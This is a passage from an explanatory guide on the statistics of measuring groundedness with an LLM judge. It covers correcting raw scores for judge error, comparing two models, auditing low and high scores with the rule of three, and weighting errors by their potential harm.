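With the Rogan-Gladen correction, using a judge can give a worse estimate than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the answers are grounded, both must be above about 85% for the judge to help. If 96% of the answers are grounded, both must be above about 97%, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, was accurate enough to help, though GPT-4.1-mini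 was on an easier benchmark.

An important advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the labelled sample can contain a different share of grounded answers from the set under test. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.5 gives a live service a raw score of 0.97, and the labelled sample comes from a harder benchmark where only 79% of answers are grounded. On that sample, the judge's pass rate is about 10 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the service's true rate of 0.96, whereas subtracting 10 points from the raw score would give 0.87.

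PPI++ is therefore better when people can label a random sample of the answers under test, while Rogan-Gladen is better when the labels come from elsewhere or include extra ungrounded examples. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. So evaluators who look at the first labels before choosing which answers to label next need one of the newer variants.

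Both methods can fail if people and the judge agree on every labelled answer, which is likely when nearly all answers are grounded. Prediction-powered inference then treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers to the labelled sample, one false pass and one false alarm, and disclosing that they were added. This leaves the estimate about the same but widens the interval.

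### Comparing two models

Developers comparing the groundedness of two systems can go badly wrong if they measure the judge's error rates once and use them for both, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. A judge, Mistral Large, was given their reasoning without the final answers and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The test concerned correctness rather than groundedness, but the statistics are the same.

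| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Raw score | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 0.806 | 0.665 | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) |

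Gemma was better, but the raw scores put Qwen well ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma treated the correct answers that the judge had rejected as real mistakes, and dividing by a J of 0.38 magnified their effect. Only PPI++ ranked Gemma ahead of Qwen, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

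Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model, along with an interval for the difference. In biology this interval was far from zero, which was a clear warning against using a shared correction. In mathematics it included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind when the two models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe.

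High agreement with people doesn't make raw scores safe to compare either. In one of Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is usually called almost perfect agreement. Tests on its raw scores still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, compared with the usual standard of 5%.

### What to report beside a score

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for published results. Fiedler asks for the correction method, the size and origin of the labelled sample, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and the sources of uncertainty that the final interval covers. Arawjo adds the judge's exact version and prompt, how people chose and labelled the sample, and how well the labellers agreed. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and warns against adjusting the judge's prompt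 on the same answers later used to measure its errors, because this makes the judge look better than it is.

A short report for the example with 68 ungrounded labels might read:

> The raw score was 0.97 on 1,000 answers. On separate labelled answers, the judge passed 249 of 252 grounded answers and rejected 34 of 68 ungrounded ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a rate of 0.96, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.00 that accounts for uncertainty in both samples.

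Even a developer without the resources to correct the score can state how many ungrounded answers the judge has been shown to catch. If the judge's errors are too uncertain for a useful interval, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the best figure.

### What the correction takes for granted

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled sample and on the answers under test, but they often differ, as the two FACTS tests showed. Correcting a raw score of 0.97 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rates from the first test gives an impossible 1.05, while using its rates from the second gives 0.87. Ravikumar's judge was wrong on 2% of films, 8% of businesses and 22% of toys. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and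 then combining the results. Each group needs its own ungrounded examples for this.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, and small labelling errors matter more when ungrounded answers are rare. Suppose 960 of 1,000 labelled answers are grounded, but people wrongly mark 19 of those (2%) as ungrounded. The group labelled ungrounded then contains 59 answers, about a third of which are grounded. A judge with a true specificity of 0.9 will appear to have a specificity of only 0.61, because it correctly passes those 19. The corrected rate will be 94%, the share people marked as grounded, instead of the true 96%, because the correction can only estimate how people would have labelled all the answers.

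Those labellers compare answers only with the source, so the corrected 0.96 is still a rate of groundedness. An answer that repeats the misprinted date from the Eiffel Tower leaflet counts as grounded.

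## How should a high average with a few low scores be read?

Most groundedness evaluations produce a high average with a few low scores. Some of the low scores are the judge's mistakes, and some ungrounded answers receive high scores, so readers should examine both groups.

### The usual shape

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) gives typical figures from the logs of six versions of a question-answering system, each tested on 76 questions. The average Ragas scores ranged from 0.963 to 0.980 and the medians from 0.98 to 1.00, but the lowest individual scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.812. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) shows the pattern even more clearly. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.98 for faithfulness with one of the paper's prompting methods. At least three quarters of its outputs scored 1.00, but the lowest scored 0.75.

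A mean and standard deviation describe such scores poorly because they suggest a bell curve, with similar numbers of scores above and below the average. The system version with the lowest score, 0.667, had a mean of 0.968 and a standard deviation of 0.048. One standard deviation above that mean is 1.016, which is above the maximum possible score. If the scores followed a bell curve, a score of 0.667 would occur less than once in a billion answers, but it occurred in a set of 76.

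Suppose a judge scores each of 1,000 answers by the share of its claims that are supported. Of these answers, 970 score 1.0, 15 score 0.8, 10 score 0.5 and 5 score 0.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.987 |
| Standard deviation | 0.089 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| 5th percentile | 1.0 |
| 1st percentile | 0.5 |
| Share of answers below 0.8 | 1.5% |
| Answers with any unsupported claim | 30 |

The first four rows don't show that five answers had no support. Even the 5th percentile is 1.0, because only 3% of the answers scored lower. The last three rows are more useful, and a developer can report them in one sentence: "The judge found an unsupported claim in 30 of 1,000 answers, 15 of which scored below 0.8 and 5 of which scored 0." The mean can't replace them because the same average can come from many small errors or a few complete failures, as the earlier example with 100 answers showed.

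The developer should choose the threshold before seeing the scores, since moving it from "below 0.8" to "0.8 or below" would raise the count from 15 to 30. Short answers can also score higher because they have fewer chances to contain an unsupported claim. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the fastest system had the highest mean, which the paper attributes partly to a prompt that told the model to answer in one sentence.

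The same paper argues that in safety-critical uses, raising the lowest score matters more than improving the mean. That is a reasonable goal, and the lowest score is easy to understand, but in each set it came from a single answer, and a larger set would probably have contained a worse one. The 1st percentile is more stable if there are enough answers to calculate it.

### What the low scores contain

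Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 answers are ungrounded, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.5. The judge rejects half of the 40 ungrounded answers, or 20. It also rejects 1% of the 960 grounded answers, or about 10, which accounts for the rest of the 30 low scores.

| | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Ungrounded | 20 | 20 | 40 |
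| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A third of the low scores are false alarms, and half of the ungrounded answers have high scores. A developer who treated the low scores as a complete list of errors would rewrite 10 grounded answers and miss 20 ungrounded ones.

The split depends on the judge and on how common errors are. In the table below, each row differs from the first in one way, except the last row, which uses GPT-5's error rates from the second FACTS test.

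| Case | Ungrounded answers | Low scores | Real errors among them | False alarms | Errors among the high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 of 970 |
| Specificity of 0.9 | 40 | 46 | 36 | 10 | 4 of 954 |
| Sensitivity of 0.999 | 40 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 20 of 979 |
| Rarer errors | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 of 985 |
| GPT-5's error rates | 40 | 290 | 27 | 263 | 13 of 710 |

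The judge with a specificity of 0.9 gives more low scores than the original one to the same answers, so a longer list of failures can be a sign of a better judge. Raising the sensitivity to 0.999 makes nearly every low score a real error, but leaves just as many errors among the high scores. Checking only the low scores would therefore make the judge look better than it is.

When ungrounded answers become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the answers are grounded either way. With 10 ungrounded answers instead of 40, two thirds of the low scores are false alarms. So as a team improves its system, a growing share of its low scores may be false alarms. With GPT-5's error rates, more than nine in ten low scores would be false alarms.

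Some false alarms come from the rules for which statements need support. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly covers, ran Ragas on 20 answers that its author had labelled by hand. Every answer scored below 1, including five that the author judged free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off would have separated those five from the rest. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the text, and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The sample is tiny and the questions were deliberately unusual, but the study shows that an answer can lose points for admitting that it lacks information.

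### Reading the low scores and sampling the high ones

An auditor can check every low-scoring answer because there are few of them. In the example, checking the 30 low-scoring answers against their sources would reveal the 20 real errors and 10 false alarms. The auditor would learn nothing about the other 970 answers this way, so they also need to check a random sample of those.

A different kind of audit offers a parallel. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag benchmark questions whose official answers looked wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The flags were clearly useful, but when few questions are flagged, most of the problems can still be among the unflagged ones. At those rates, a set of 1,000 questions with 30 flagged would have about 24 problems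 among the flagged questions and 29 among the rest.

A sample of the high scores may contain no errors at all. That doesn't show that there are none, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share *p* of the answers are ungrounded, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

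| Answers checked, no errors found | 95% upper limit | Errors that could remain among 970 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 29 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |

In the example, 20 of the 970 high-scoring answers contain errors, so each check has about a 2% chance of finding one. The chance that 100 checks miss all of them is (1 − 20/970)¹⁰⁰ = 0.12, or about one in eight. (It is 0.11 if the auditor never draws the same answer twice.) An auditor could therefore check 100 answers, find no errors and wrongly conclude that none of the high-scoring answers contain any. The rule of three guards against this mistake because its upper limit of 29 errors is above the actual 20.

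More often, the sample will contain an error or two. If the auditor finds 2 in 100, the best estimate is that 2% of the high scores, or about 19 answers, are ungrounded. Adding the 20 errors from the low scores gives 39 in total and an estimated true rate of 96%. But the 95% interval for 2 errors in 100 checks runs from 0.2% to 7%, so the true rate for all 1,000 answers could be from 91% to 98%. This estimate takes 130 human checks and doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

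The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes in its account of how drug companies put limits on the rates of side effects that no trial has observed. An audit that finds no errors can therefore provide very little information about the topic that matters most. For example, if only 40 of the 100 checked answers are about medicines and none of the 100 contains an error, the limit on the error rate is 3% for the high scores as a whole but 3/40, or 7.5%, for the answers about medicines.

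People who know that an answer scored 1.0 may read it less carefully. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, warn that when an AI system is accurate, people can become more likely to miss its errors because they come to trust its output. An auditor can reduce this risk by mixing low-scoring and high-scoring answers and hiding the scores until people have labelled every answer.

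### Chance or a pattern?

Once people have confirmed the real errors, the next step is to check whether they have something in common. A single misread date may be an accident, but ten errors on the same type of document probably have a cause that someone can fix.

Errors in other tasks often cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. For three combinations of model and problem, a single value was present in 81% to 86% of the failures. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made most of its mistakes on a problem about juggling balls when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that several models, when asked for the second of two events,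 named the first more than 85% of the time. Neither study tested groundedness, but both show that a model with a tiny overall error rate can still fail nearly always on certain inputs.

A developer can look for such clusters by labeling every answer by topic, document type, length and number of retrieved passages, then comparing the low scores with the whole set. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are based on scanned tables. If the 30 low scores were spread at random, about 3 would come from that group. Finding 12 would be strong evidence of a pattern, because chance would produce at least that many less than once in 50,000 times.

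Weaker clusters are easy to overrate. If the developer divides the answers into ten equal topics and topic makes no difference, there is still a more than one in five chance that at least one topic will have seven or more of the 30 low scores. A cluster found this way is only a suspicion until it reappears in new answers. The developer should also check whether the low scores in the cluster are false alarms, because a judge can have trouble with scanned tables too.

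Missing passages are a common cause of low scores. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* describes a question about the fees at two investment firms, Vanguard and Scottrade. The system retrieved passages about Vanguard's fees, but the one about Scottrade ranked eighth and never reached the model. The model described Vanguard's fees correctly but invented Scottrade's, and its answer scored 0.67. When the system added the opening words of the source document to each passage, the model could detect that it had no Scottrade document. It then responded that it lacked the information, and this answer scored 1.0. The paper also suggests that some low scores occurred because an overly strict filter had discarded 13 or 14 of 15 retrieved passages.

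Missing source passages can also raise a score. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several retrieval methods, which all scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness. A run with no documents scored 0.978, because the metric penalized only claims that contradicted the source and there was nothing to contradict. An audit of high scores should therefore check for answers that had no source text.

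### What repeated judging adds

A judge may give an answer a low score by chance. In Microsoft's tests of repeated ratings, described by kaiqi, GPT-4.1-mini rated one input 100 times and gave it a 5 in 62 runs, a 4 in 34 and a 3 in 4. If 1,000 answers were all equally good and the judge varied in this way, about 40 would get a 3, which is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They would look like a small group of bad answers even though they were as good as the rest. The judge in that test was rating whether an AI agent had understood the user, so groundedness scores may vary by a different amount.

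Running the judge again on the low scores shows which are stable, but it can also hide real errors. In the example with 30 low scores, suppose each verdict is independent of the last. A second run would clear nearly all of the 10 false alarms, but also 10 of the 20 real errors. If the developer then counts only the answers the judge rejected twice, 30 of the 40 ungrounded answers will go unnoticed instead of 20.

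It is safer to run the judge twice on all 1,000 answers and read every answer that it rejects at least once. If the two verdicts are independent, this would catch 30 of the 40 ungrounded answers and also flag about 19 grounded ones. The gain is smaller if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always gives the same verdict, a second run adds nothing, so stable verdicts are not evidence that the judge is right.

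A separate test is to have the system answer the same question ten times. If it makes the same unsupported claim in nine of the answers, the cause probably lies in the question or the retrieved passages, whereas a claim that appears once is more likely an accident. Kim and colleagues used this principle when they took a majority vote over several answers to each problem. The vote removed many of the accidental failures, and the remaining failures were even more concentrated on particular inputs.

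### Why 0.97 and 0.98 may be a tie

When most scores are close to the maximum, systems have little room to outscore one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer distinguishes well between the models of interest, and notes that a small gap between two scores may then be no larger than the effect of chance or a change of prompt.

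Chance can produce a difference as small as that between 0.97 and 0.98. If two systems each answer 1,000 questions and the judge rejects 30 answers from one and 20 from the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.024, which includes zero, so the systems may be equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, a developer would need about 3,800 answers from each system. Using the same questions for both can reduce that number.

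A larger sample won't help if the judge treats the two systems differently, as it did in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the grounded answers from one system and 1% from the other, those errors alone would create a gap of about one point.

In *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), three people rated 100 answers from a system that searches Denmark's national encyclopedia. Faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was only 0.01. It was 0.50 for relevance, where the ratings varied more. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha for faithfulness to the narrow range of ratings and conclude that faithfulness is almost constant in this system.

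The narrow range can't fully explain the alpha of 0.01. If all three people had given the same few answers low ratings, alpha would have been close to 1 even though most ratings were 5s. Instead, when one person gave a low rating, the others were hardly more likely than chance to agree. Some of the low ratings may have been more than noise, since the average human ratings correlated at 0.59 with an AI judge's scores. Still, a few low scores from one person are weak evidence about which answers are bad.

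Errors in the human labels also limit what a high score can show. Vendrow and colleagues re-examined parts of 15 older benchmarks that researchers considered saturated. On most of them, faulty questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The problem was worst in a test of questions about images, where the team discarded 352 of 600 examples. But almost every model still made mistakes on the corrected questions, so the faulty labels had obscured real failures. When labels are wrong as often as the system is, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the last few missing points reflect errors by the system or errors in the test.

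Groundedness benchmarks have the same problem. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewers found that about 16% of the examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, enough to change the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck, a small specialized judge, led OpenAI's o1 by 0.7 points before the corrections and trailed it by 4.2 points afterwards, falling from second to fifth place among nine judges. The examples in those benchmarks are harder than ordinary answers, so a company's own labels may contain fewer errors, but even a 1% error rate is as large as the gap between 0.97 and 0.98.

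Two systems that tie on a saturated test may still differ in reliability. All the models that Kim and colleagues compared were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Vendrow and colleagues report the number of errors instead of accuracy for this reason. If a rise from 0.97 to 0.98 is real, it removes a third of the errors.

### Some errors matter more than others

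In all the counts so far, a wrong opening time and a wrong drug dose are one error each. A developer can instead weight each error by the harm it could do. Suppose a mild error counts as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24, and two medical chatbots each give 1,000 answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers grounded | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mild errors | 20 | 8 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 2 |
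| Weighted total | 20 | 56 |

Chatbot B has the better groundedness score and half as many errors, but its weighted error total is almost three times as high. The weights are judgments about harm rather than measurements. If a severe error counted as 5 instead of 24, Chatbot B would have the slightly lower total, at 18.

*First, do NOHARM* applies this kind of weighting to real medical cases. Its benchmark consists of 100 consultations in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variations on them. Physicians rated how much good or harm 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, would do. Errors with more serious consequences lower an AI system's score more. Across 20 language models and 4 medical search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

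More than 80% of those severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed, which a groundedness score doesn't count. Weighting the low scores by severity would therefore help with false dosages but not with missing warnings, which need a separate check for completeness.

Such analysis is still uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one had analysed the risk to patients from the model's errors. When researchers measure harm, they may report only an average. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 hospital visits had a low potential for harm on average. This suggests that the typical error was minor, but an average harm rating, like an average groundedness score, can hide one dangerous error among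 many harmless ones.

A developer can also use the severity of possible errors to decide which answers people should read. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring medical answers by whether they contain risky language, such as treatment instructions, warnings about when not to take a drug, or statements about urgency. This identifies the answers in which an error could do the most harm, though it doesn't show whether an answer is wrong. An auditor could read all the high-risk answers, whatever their groundedness scores, and a sample of the rest.

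If there are too many risky answers to read them all, the rule of three can be used to work out how many to sample. It would take about 3,000 checks with no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosage answers are ungrounded. After only 100 checks with no errors, 3% could still be ungrounded, which would be 300 answers a month in a service that gives 10,000 dosage answers a month.
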